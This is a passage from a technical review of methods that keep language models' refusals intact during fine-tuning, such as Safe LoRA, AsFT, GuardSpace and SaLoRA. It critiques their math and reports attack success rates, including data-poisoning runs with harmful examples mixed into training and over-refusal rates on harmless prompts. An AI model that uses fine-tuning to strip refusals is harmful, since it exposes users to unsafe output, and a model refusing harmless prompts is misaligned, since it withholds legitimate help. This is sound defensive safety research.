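
In the table, utility is the share of problems solved or reviews classified correctly.

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: utility | Film reviews: ASR | Film reviews: utility | Code: ASR | Code: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
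| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC's penalty was too weak for mathematics, where the model still answered 44.8% of harmful prompts, and too strong for code, where the model lost more than half of its coding score. A different λ for each task might have worked better, and one result per task isn't enough to determine the best trade-off EWC can reach. Still, DER was safer on all three tasks and had a much higher coding score.

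This is probably because DER checks the model's behaviour on safety prompts throughout training, whereas EWC relies on an approximation made before training starts. An advantage of EWC is that a trainer can compute F once and then discard the safety examples, but DER needs very few of them. In a test with 10% harmful data mixed into the mathematics problems, cutting DER's store from 250 examples to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A company with enough safety data to estimate F could probably replay some of it instead.

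Replay also has drawbacks. After the contaminated mathematics run, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF refused only 3.0%, but its ASR jumped to 55.6% when the share of harmful data rose to a fifth. Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC before the contaminated tests because it had performed poorly on benign data.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

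Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, tried to separate the part of a LoRA update that affects safety from the part that serves the task. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, finds the directions in which F is largest (its leading eigenvectors) and builds a projection P onto them. It then splits the update BA in two and penalises each part separately:

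```
ΔW_A = P (BA)            "alignment-critical" part
ΔW_T = (I − P)(BA)       "task-specific" part

loss = L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖M^½ ΔW_T‖² + collision penalty
```

The λ_A term is the earlier quadratic form, applied only to the most sensitive directions. M is an optional weighting for the task part, and the collision penalty discourages overlap between the two parts. Because eigenvectors can point in any direction, this design could in principle avoid the problem with EWC's diagonal approximation.

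Its main weakness is how the team compute F. They take the gradients of the task loss, so the leading directions are the ones that matter most for the user's data. They even write that a larger eigenvalue "signals higher task relevance", yet they treat these directions as critical to alignment. In support, they report that moving the weights along them reduced refusals on DriftCheck, their own test set. That is weak evidence of a special link to safety, because a change that strongly affects a model's outputs in general may well disturb refusals too.

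Half of the collision penalty also appears to have no effect. This half is the squared cosine of the angle between ΔW_A and ΔW_T. The cosine is always zero because an orthogonal projection and its complement produce orthogonal parts. Removing the term should make no difference, but Das and colleagues report that drift rose by about 11% without it. Either their code differs from the formulas or something else caused the increase, such as random variation between runs.

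An aligned Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of DriftCheck's 5,000 unsafe prompts. After fine-tuning on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. Average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell by less than 0.4 points. Das and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in drift, but by their own figures the method prevented the whole 20-point loss and raised the refusal rate by a point. The safe half of DriftCheck consists of ordinary factual questions, so the test would not reveal whether a model had begun refusing harmless requests that sound alarming. All the refusal results come from one model family. Given these inconsistencies, the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily.

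### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

The method in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reverses the roles in EWC. It starts from a model that has already lost some of its refusals, and uses curvature to protect the user's task while it restores them. The aim is:

```
maximise     L_harm(θ)
subject to   L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_tuned) + 0.1
```

L_harm is the loss on harmful text, so raising it makes that text less probable. The basic step is Δθ = H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of L_harm and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. If the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions and g is (1, 1), the step is (0.01, 1), so nearly all the movement is in the direction that affects the task loss less.

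The team work only with the LoRA weights and use L-BFGS to estimate H⁻¹ from about ten recorded pairs of weight changes and gradient changes, without ever computing H in full. Some of the pairs come from harmful text, so the estimate includes some curvature from outside the task. They repeat the procedure three times, using 50 harmful examples to compute g. Peak memory was 48.9 GB, compared with 22 GB for ordinary LoRA training.

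Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly with LoRA raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% on 382 AdvBench prompts. The restoration brought the rate down to 3.0% while raising the loss on Dolly only from 1.2 to 1.3. After full fine-tuning, the method cut the rate from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama-2, leaving much of the damage in place.

Restoration partly reversed the loss of safety under attack. When the team started each model's answer with four words of compliant text, the original Llama-3.1 gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the restored model 63.0%.

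Curvature seems to matter here. With a similar limit on weight changes, following the gradient of L_harm alone left the harmful response rate at 24.5% and cut the score on a science exam from 51.8% to 30.5%. The restored model scored 53.3% on the exam.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* explains its method's success with the broader claim that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of the loss on harmful content and so leaves safety intact in a distinct region of the loss landscape. The main evidence is the correlation between the losses on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, which was 0.992 to 0.995 for LoRA and 0.852 to 0.990 for full fine-tuning. For other kinds of text, correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. An earlier preprint also reported lower correlations for harmful content in two further models, 0.771 for Mistral and 0.799 for Gemma 2, which the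 journal version omits.

A high correlation shows that the examples kept their relative order and spacing. It would be exactly 1 if every harmful example became more probable by the same amount, however unsafe the model had become. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 had a correlation of 0.990 but gave harmful answers to 42% of prompts.

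The losses are also strangely high. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of about 10.4 per token, but the original model averaged 11.35 on the harmful examples. The formatting of the examples may therefore account for much of the correlation.

The team also plotted the loss over a grid spanning two directions and compared the curvature before and after fine-tuning. In one Llama-3 comparison, the curvature pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. In another, which used LoRA, it changed by 12.79% and 71.98%. These plots cover only two of billions of directions. Cao and colleagues provide better support for the idea that safety is recoverable. They found that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests internally after their refusals had weakened.

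The restoration results also show that the loss on harmful text predicts refusals poorly. One of the simpler methods raised this loss from 8.8 to 44.0 and still left 22.0% of responses harmful, while the curvature-aware method raised it only to 15.5 and left 3.0% harmful. Protecting the task probably keeps the model's text coherent, so that proper refusals replace harmful answers as those become less likely.

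### FW-SSR penalises activations

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen the prompts sent to other AI systems. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and proposed a defence called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR). Despite its name, it is not a Fisher penalty on weights. It penalises changes in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for a particular input:

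```
penalty = average over safety prompts of Σ ‖ F̂ ⊙ U (h − h₀) ‖²
```

h is a layer's activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the same layer's activation in the original model, and the sum runs over several layers. U picks out 32 directions that help separate harmful from harmless prompts. F̂ contains one number for each direction, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To get F̂, the team average the squared activation (Uh)² along each direction and rescale the results so their mean is 1.

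True Fisher information depends on how the output probabilities respond to each direction, whereas an average squared activation measures only how large the activation is. Suppose one direction always has an activation of 5 that later layers ignore, and another has an activation of 0.1 that the refusal depends on. Fisher information would give the first direction no weight, but FW-SSR gives it 2,500 times the weight of the second. The penalty squares F̂, so the ratio there is 6.25 million.

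FW-SSR also runs safety prompts through both models during training, which makes it closer to replay than to EWC. It increases λ, which sets its strength, when the task and safety gradients point in opposite directions and reduces it when they agree.

Hossain and colleagues chose activations partly because they consider EWC incompatible with LoRA. Alssum and colleagues used the two together, which is possible because a trainer can apply the penalty to the product BA. Applying it to a new adapter's A and B separately would work badly, because B starts at zero, which makes the initial gradient for A zero, so every Fisher entry for A would also be zero. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricting only weights or only activations is not enough, and restricts both.

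The most dramatic result for FW-SSR comes from IBM's Granite Guardian. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 75% with FW-SSR. These rates come from a keyword search of responses to only 20 harmful prompts, so they represent 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The model fine-tuned without FW-SSR didn't comply with any of the prompts either, because all of its answers were incoherent or off-topic.

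In that model's last layer, the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations was exactly 0.00, and so was the cosine similarity with the original activations. A numerical fault that set every activation to zero would produce the same figures, so the collapse may come from a broken training run rather than a loss of safety in a working model.

Keyword refusals are a poor measure for guard models, which are built to classify prompts. By this measure, the original LlamaGuard refused only 5% of the harmful prompts, and fine-tuning raised the rate to 15%.

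The results for WildGuard, another guard model, are more convincing because they use four standard sets of harmful prompts and a separate model as judge. The attack success rate (ASR) was 9.2% for the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.6% after fine-tuning with FW-SSR. Since FW-SSR trains on safety prompts throughout, this result is stronger evidence for continued safety training than for Fisher weighting.

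## Keeping updates along the alignment direction

Estimating a Fisher matrix for safety takes safety prompts. Safe LoRA and AsFT need none, because they find their directions by subtracting one set of weights from another. For each weight matrix, they compute:

```
V = W_aligned − W_unaligned
```

The aligned model is usually a released chat model, and the unaligned one is its base model. This approach assumes that alignment training moved the weights along V and made the model safe, so moving them further along V should be safe too, while moving them in other directions may undo the alignment.

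### How Safe LoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the update after ordinary LoRA training has finished. They treat each adapted matrix separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get V.
2. Build from V a matrix C, meant to project onto the subspace that V spans.
3. Multiply the update ΔW by C, and compute the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW.
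4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

They take a low similarity as a sign that the update has moved away from the alignment direction. A higher τ changes more matrices, which should make the model safer but somewhat worse at the task.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat, which had an ASR of 3.0% before fine-tuning. MT-Bench scores general chat quality out of 10, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

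| Training data | Utility before | LoRA: ASR | LoRA: utility | Safe LoRA: ASR | Safe LoRA: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 6.31 (MT-Bench) | 95.8% | 4.54 | 3.0% | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 34% (ROUGE-1) | 45.5% | 50.7% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 6.31 (MT-Bench) | 86.7% | 5.06 | 6.7% | 5.62 |

These are large improvements for a method that needs no training and no data. It is much less clear that they come from projection.

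### What the projector does

The exact projector in the paper is the standard formula for projecting onto the columns of V:

```
Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ
```

It keeps the part of each column of ΔW that some combination of V's columns can produce, and removes the rest. This restricts the update only if V's columns leave some directions out. If V is square and has full rank, they leave out nothing:

```
V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I
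```

Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which in Llama-2-7B are square (4,096 × 4,096). Alignment training that adjusts all the weights will normally change such a matrix at least slightly in every direction, so we should expect V to have full rank. If it does, every update equals its own projection, the similarity is always 1, and Safe LoRA changes nothing.

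*AsFT* reports an "effective rank" of about 700 for V in Llama-2-7B, out of a maximum of about 4,000. This measure is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, so a value below the maximum is not evidence that V leaves out any directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 410 but a true rank of 4,096.

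The exact projector unexpectedly reduced harmfulness in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, and the model trained on harmful examples scored 4.66 without projection and 1.18 with the exact projector. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66. V may have had a lower rank than expected, or the computed inverse of VᵀV may have been inaccurate. Inverting VᵀV involves dividing by the squares of V's singular values, which magnifies rounding errors when some of those values are tiny.

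For their main results, the team replaced the exact projector with a faster approximation:

```
C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖_F
```

‖V‖_F is the length of V. Computing C took 0.0086 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version. Even at 2.17 seconds for each of Llama-2's 64 adapted matrices, the exact version would take little more than two minutes, so the saving is small in practice. And the approximation is a different operation. Take V = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

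```
V Vᵀ = diag(9, 1)      ‖V‖_F = √10 ≈ 3.16      C ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32)
```

Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, but this is not true of C. C multiplies one direction by 2.85 and the other by 0.32, so applying it twice multiplies them by 8.1 and 0.1. Unlike a projector, C also depends on the length of V. If V were a hundred times smaller, C would be too, and it would multiply the two directions by only about 0.03 and 0.003.

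"Projecting onto V" could in fact mean three things, which treat the update ΔW = diag(1, 1) quite differently:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the part of ΔW along the single direction V | diag(1.2, 0.4) |
| Exact projector onto V's columns | diag(1, 1) |
| Approximation used in Safe LoRA | diag(2.85, 0.32) |

In a real model, C probably shrinks the update in every direction. The largest factor by which C multiplies any direction is σ₁²/‖V‖_F, where σ₁ is V's largest singular value. An effective rank of 700 across 4,096 singular values implies that ‖V‖_F is at least 700σ₁/64, or about 11σ₁, so this factor is at most about σ₁/11. C therefore shrinks every direction unless σ₁ is about 11 or more. Alignment training usually makes small changes to the weights, so σ₁ is probably far below that. The estimate is rough because 700 is an average over many matrices.

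The similarity test uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. An update confined to the weaker direction of diag(3, 1) therefore has a similarity of 1, although C would shrink it to a third of its size. The test also ignores sign. The update ΔW = −V turns the aligned model back into the unaligned one, the worst outcome the method is supposed to prevent. Its similarity is exactly 1 under the exact projector and 0.96 under the approximation, so Safe LoRA would let it through at any ordinary threshold.

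### Does the direction of V matter?

If C mostly shrinks updates, applying it to every matrix should roughly restore the original model. Hsu and colleagues applied it to every matrix after training on harmful examples alone, and got an ASR of 3.0% and an MT-Bench score of 6.34, compared with 3.0% and 6.31 for the original model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also ended up close to its original scores (6.4% and 5.05, against 7.3% and 5.18), so deleting the update would have worked as well. Harmful training had lowered the MT-Bench score, so its recovery doesn't mean that the model kept something useful from fine-tuning.

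They also tried a different unaligned model, the chat model after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. V is then a harmful update with its sign reversed, so a true projection onto it should keep much of what the method is meant to remove. But both choices of V gave almost the same low harmfulness scores after harmful fine-tuning, which is much easier to explain if C simply shrinks the update than if the direction of V matters.

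The summarisation result is better evidence for the method. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA changed only seven of the 64 matrices, and the model kept nearly all of its gain on the task while its ASR fell by more than 36 points. So Safe LoRA was not just undoing the fine-tuning, though it may have been doing so in those seven matrices. The experiments don't include a run that deletes their updates outright. Safe LoRA worked less well on Gemma, where it reduced ASR from 93.3% to 32.4% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.5 points.

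In a later test, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026, *CSULoRA*) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, then applied Safe LoRA with its default τ of 0.5. ASR fell from 48.9% to 4.0% in Gemma, with no loss on the task, but rose from 60.6% to 62.1% in Llama. At τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA changed so few matrices that it made almost no difference. A user would therefore need safety tests to tune τ well for each model, which weakens the claim that the method needs no data.

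CSULoRA repairs the projector. It keeps only as many of V's leading singular directions as it needs to cover 95% of V's squared length, so the subspace really does leave directions out. It restricts the inputs to which the update responds as well as the outputs it produces. The part of the update inside both subspaces stays as it is, and each of the other three parts shrinks by a factor that depends on its size:

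```
factor = 1 / (1 + λ)
λ = (squared length of the part) / (squared length of the inside part + 5% of the total)
```

If 10% of the squared length is inside both subspaces and 70% is outside both, λ for the outside part is 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7, and the method keeps about 18% of that part.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report an ASR of 1.7% for Llama and 1.4% for Gemma, slightly below the rates before fine-tuning. Llama kept about 60% of its improvement on the task and Gemma kept all of it. These results are much better than Safe LoRA's on Llama, though the team detected refusals by searching for common phrases. A comparison with an update of the same reduced length but unchanged direction would be useful, since the formula shrinks whatever part dominates outside the subspace.

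### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

AsFT applies a similar idea during training. It splits the update into a part along the alignment direction and a part across it, and penalises the second:

```
loss = L_task + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²
```

The argument for this comes from a comparison of two directions. One is the alignment direction, and the other, d_harm, is the change produced by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples. The team moved the weights along each and recorded the largest change the model could tolerate before it became unsafe:

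| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along d_harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This is the "narrow safety basin" of *AsFT*, long in the alignment direction and thin across it. The measurements support the claim that the basin is long, but the claim that it is thin is doubtful, because d_harm is only one of billions of directions orthogonal to V, and the team picked it because it destroys safety. Being orthogonal to V doesn't make a direction dangerous, since random directions are almost orthogonal to V as well, and Peng and colleagues found a wide basin in those, which *AsFT* also plots.

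The team also argue that d_harm is closer to orthogonal to V than chance would predict. They report an average cosine of 0.00063 between d_harm and V, compared with 0.0085 between random directions and V. The second number can't be right for whole models. By the formula given earlier, random directions in a model of seven billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001, and even within one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it should be about 0.0002. Perhaps the team averaged cosines over much shorter pieces of the weights. Either way, the baseline is too high to show that harmful updates avoid V.

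If the alignment direction is a single direction in weight space, nearly all of the weight change that any task needs is orthogonal to it. Penalizing the orthogonal part of an update is then almost the same as simply penalizing distance from the aligned model.

The matrix version has the same problem as Safe LoRA. With the exact projector and a square V of full rank, I − C is zero and the penalty disappears. The 2025 preprint of *AsFT* uses Safe LoRA's approximation for efficiency, while the version published at AAAI 2026 gives only the exact formula. Under the approximation, V = diag(3, 1) produces penalty weights of 3.41 and 0.47, so the penalty is about seven times as strong in the main alignment direction as in the other, which is the opposite of the intended effect. If V is a hundred times smaller, the weights are 0.94 and 0.99, and the penalty is nearly uniform. Based on the earlier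 estimate of C, I guess that the penalty is also nearly uniform for real models.

The ablation that penalises movement along the alignment direction, instead of away from it, may not show that direction matters. Harmful answers stayed common at every value of λ, but if C is tiny, so is ‖CΔW‖², and penalising it would do nothing regardless of what V represents. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² would show whether direction matters, but none of the six baselines uses that penalty.

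The reported results are good, whatever the mechanism. This table shows them for Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. A separate model judged the answers to harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the share it judged unsafe.

| Task | Harmful score: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Task score: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 48.0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 94.5 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
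| News topics | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 23.8 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 49.8 | 54.7 | 58.9 |

On average, AsFT's harmful score was 7.6 points lower than Safe LoRA's, and its task score was 3.4 points higher. On the news task, it had the lowest harmful score of all the methods in Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. With full fine-tuning, it added about 8% to both training time and memory. When harmful examples made up 60% of the data, it still allowed 22.0% of harmful answers, compared with 64.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

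The apparent gain in mathematics may be a mistake. In the main comparison, GSM8K accuracy rises from 23.8% without the penalty to 26.0% with λ = 1, but the preprint's separate test of different λ values reverses these two numbers. The harmful score at λ = 1 also differs between the two (14.4% in one and 3.2% in the other). A small loss of accuracy is more plausible than a gain, since accuracy falls steadily as λ rises further, to 15.6% at λ = 100. Comparisons by other teams are a better guide to how much AsFT reduces accuracy.

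### What the alignment difference contains

Both methods require an unaligned counterpart of the model. Developers of the Llama and Qwen families publish one, and a company that fine-tunes its own models will have one too. When none is available, a variant of AsFT can find harmful directions from harmful data and steer updates away from them. In the default news test, this variant lowered the harmful score from 17.6% to 9.6%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 4.0%. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the variant scored 26.0% and standard AsFT scored 6.0%.

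The more serious assumption is that V mainly reflects safety, even though alignment training also teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that V includes instruction tuning. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), which uses the same difference to decide which layers' updates to remove, also describes the aligned model as trained for both safety and instruction following. If refusals account for a small share of V, an update could lie mostly along V and still damage refusals.

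Some evidence suggests that the choice of reference model makes little difference. When applying Safe LoRA to Qwen-2, *SafeMERGE* (2025) built the subspace once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections were identical. This could mean that V captures safety well in both cases, or that the operator is insensitive to what V contains. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests the assumption more directly by separating the effects of general alignment from those of safety-only training.

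### Moving along V or avoiding sensitive directions

Fisher-based methods use different directions from Safe LoRA and AsFT, which is why their advice seems to be the reverse. The alignment direction, V, is the direction in which alignment training moved the weights, whereas the alignment-sensitive directions are those in which a small change to the finished model alters its behaviour most. AsFT keeps updates along the alignment direction and treats the orthogonal directions as dangerous. Springer and colleagues say that updates along the sensitive directions degrade safety, while updates orthogonal to them should preserve it, at least at first.

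The two can therefore both be right if V is insensitive at the aligned model. Suppose weight space has three orthogonal directions: V, a sensitive direction s, and a direction t that has no effect on safety. Both rules allow movement along V and forbid it along s. They differ on t, where AsFT penalises movement for no benefit. In a real model, directions like t probably far outnumber the others and would provide most of the room for learning a new task.

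V can be an insensitive direction even though alignment training produced the refusals by moving along it. In the one-weight model from the discussion of Fisher information, raising the refusal rate from 50% to 99% reduces sensitivity about 25-fold, because the rate is then close to its ceiling. A small step in either direction now changes little, and a step forward makes the model slightly safer, but a step all the way back removes everything that alignment added. Movement along V can therefore be safe when the step is small or forward, but a squared penalty or a projector treats forward and backward steps alike.

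If V is sensitive, the rules conflict, because AsFT doesn't penalise updates along V but a Fisher penalty would. A trainer with some safety prompts could check which case applies by flattening V into a vector, computing VᵀFV/‖V‖², and comparing the result with the same quantity for random directions.

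## Keeping updates out of safety-sensitive directions

Safe LoRA and AsFT look for directions in which an aligned model can move safely, while other methods look for the directions that its refusals depend on and remove those from the update. To find the directions behind refusals, a trainer gives the model harmful prompts and records either the activations that reach each layer or the gradients of the safety loss.

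Activations and gradients lead to constraints of very different strength. Suppose one token of a harmful prompt gives a weight matrix W the input x, and δ is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to W is then δxᵀ, and to first order an update ΔW changes the safety loss by:

```
δᵀ ΔW x
```

Removing the direction δxᵀ from the update makes this zero. Requiring that ΔW x = 0 also makes it zero and keeps the layer's whole output for x unchanged, but it restricts the update far more. In a matrix with 4,096 outputs, this requirement rules out 4,096 directions in weight space for each protected input direction, whereas removing δxᵀ rules out one.

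### The null-space constraint

Let X be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that a layer receives from a set of harmful prompts, with one column per token. After fine-tuning, the layer's outputs are:

```
(W + ΔW) X = W X + ΔW X
```

If ΔW X = 0, the layer's outputs on those prompts are exactly the same as before. If the trainer imposes this condition on every matrix that fine-tuning changes, the whole model's outputs on those prompts also stay the same, because each layer passes unchanged outputs to the next.

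The null space is the set of input directions orthogonal to every column of X. A trainer can find it from C = XXᵀ, whose size doesn't depend on the number of prompts. For any direction v, vᵀCv equals ‖Xᵀv‖², which is zero only if v is orthogonal to every column. The eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix Q, then P = QQᵀ projects onto the null space, and replacing ΔW with ΔWP satisfies the constraint.

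Take a layer with three inputs and one output, and two harmful prompts that produce the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Only the third input direction is orthogonal to both, so P = diag(0, 0, 1). Applying P changes the update ΔW = (1, 2, 3) to (0, 0, 3).

| Input | Change in output without P | With P |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), harmful, in X | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), harmful, in X | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0), harmful, new | 5 | 0 |
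| (1, 1, 0.5), harmful, new | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1, 2), from the user's task | 8 | 6 |

The new prompt (3, 1, 0) is protected because it is a combination of the two prompts in X. The prompt (1, 1, 0.5) is partly outside their span, so the layer's response to it still changes. If the task needs a change of 8, training will raise the remaining entry from 3 to 4, and the change in the layer's response to (1, 1, 0.5) will grow from 1.5 to 2.

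The same algebra suggests why harmless training damages refusals. Each token of the user's data adds a multiple of its own δxᵀ to the update, which changes the response to a harmful input x_h in proportion to x·x_h. This product is rarely zero because task prompts and harmful prompts share a language and a chat format.

If X contains only prompts, the guarantee covers only the first token of the answer. That token produces new inputs, which may lie outside the span. Adding the aligned model's refusals to X extends the protection to the rest of the refusal.

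Too many tokens can also leave no null space. If 520 prompts average ten tokens each, X has 5,200 columns, while most of the matrices in Llama-2-7B take only 4,096 inputs. C will then usually have no eigenvalue of exactly zero, and P will remove the entire update. In practice a trainer has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine the null-space constraint with a new starting point for LoRA. Their method, GuardSpace, has four steps:

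1. Run harmful prompts through the aligned model and compute C for each weight matrix.
2. Split WC into pieces by singular value decomposition, then multiply by C⁻¹ to express W itself as a sum of pieces.
3. Use the 128 pieces with the smallest singular values as the starting values of B and A.
4. Train B and A with the output (W′ + BAP)x. The matrix W′ is W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model is unchanged at the start, and W′ stays fixed.

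Multiplying by C (covariance preconditioning) ranks the pieces by how much they matter for harmful prompts instead of by their size alone. For example, an ordinary decomposition of W = diag(1, 5) ranks the second direction first. If harmful prompts mostly activate the first direction, so that C = diag(100, 1), then WC = diag(100, 5) and the order reverses. The team checked the ranking by deleting up to 1,024 of the lowest-ranked pieces from Llama-2-7B-chat. Its ASR stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%, whereas deleting the same number from an ordinary decomposition destroyed its refusals.

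Steps 2 and 4 pull in opposite directions, since C⁻¹ exists only if C has no zero eigenvalues and P is useful only if it has some. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add small positive values to C's diagonal when they need the inverse. They also use separate prompts for the two steps: 520 from AdvBench for the decomposition, and 520 for the projector from a set they call RealToxicityPrompts. (The reference and link they give for the latter are those of SORRY-Bench, a different set.)

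Training can still change what the higher-ranked pieces do, although the team describe them as frozen. B and A start in the low-ranked part of W and can then move anywhere the projector P allows. Without P, the harmful score was 52.0% after GSM8K training, compared with 3.6% for the full method, and 58.8% after training on the news task, compared with 17.6% for ordinary LoRA. With P and LoRA's usual starting values, the score after GSM8K was 5.2%, so P provides nearly all of the protection.

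The table gives their results for five models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were GSM8K problems and 10% were harmful.

| Model | Harmful score: original | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Accuracy: LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.4% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 4.8% | 30.0% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 65.4% |
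| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 50.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 69.8% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4% | 60.0% | 19.6% | 12.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 74.0% | 21.2% | 12.0% | 66.4% | 69.4% | 73.8% |

When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama-2's harmful score was 2.4% with GuardSpace, compared with 20.8% with AsFT. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128, while LoRA and AsFT used rank 8. Some of the accuracy gain may come from having more weights to train.

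On prompts outside X, the harmful score was 24.8% when X contained only 120 prompts and 4.4% when it contained 220. Adding more made little difference. The team also built P from ToxiGen prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested the model on 340 prompts about disability. Two answers were harmful (0.59%), the same as for the original model. This is encouraging, but all of these prompts concern prejudice against groups of people. A request for bomb-making instructions would differ more from the prompts used to build P.

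The change in activations is a more direct measure. On 180 harmful prompts from another dataset, ordinary LoRA moved the model's internal representations by 9.71 on average, while GuardSpace moved them by 1.74. So the projector removes most of the change on new prompts, but not all of it.

In one control experiment, the team replaced P with a random projector, and ASR was close to 100% from the first epoch (pass through the data). With no projector, ASR stayed low for about six epochs. This is puzzling because restricting an update to random directions should not make it do more damage than leaving it unrestricted. The random projector may have broken the model for some other reason, in which case the experiment is little evidence of whether the choice of directions matters.

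### SaLoRA protects outputs instead of inputs

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, place the projector on the other side of the adapter. They run about 300 harmful prompts through the aligned model, together with safe responses, and record the outputs WX of each layer. The 32 strongest directions in those outputs form the columns of U. The layer then becomes:

```
output = W′ x + (I − U Uᵀ) B A x
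```

Only B and A are trained. W′ again compensates for their starting values, which come from the main directions of W after adjustment using the user's own data. After training, the user can multiply the projector into B so that it doesn't slow the model down.

The equation means that fine-tuning can't change the layer's output along the 32 protected directions for any given input, including those from prompts the trainer has never seen. It can still change the output along all other directions, even for the prompts used to build U. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 0) and the adapter would add (3, 4) to the output. SaLoRA removes the 3 and keeps the 4, which may still affect refusals through later layers. With the null-space constraint, the layer's output for a prompt in X wouldn't change, but a prompt outside the span of X could lose all its protection.

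Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and tested them on the 30% of AdvBench prompts that they had not used to build U. Llama Guard judged the answers. These are the shares of harmful answers for adapters of rank 16:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
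| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

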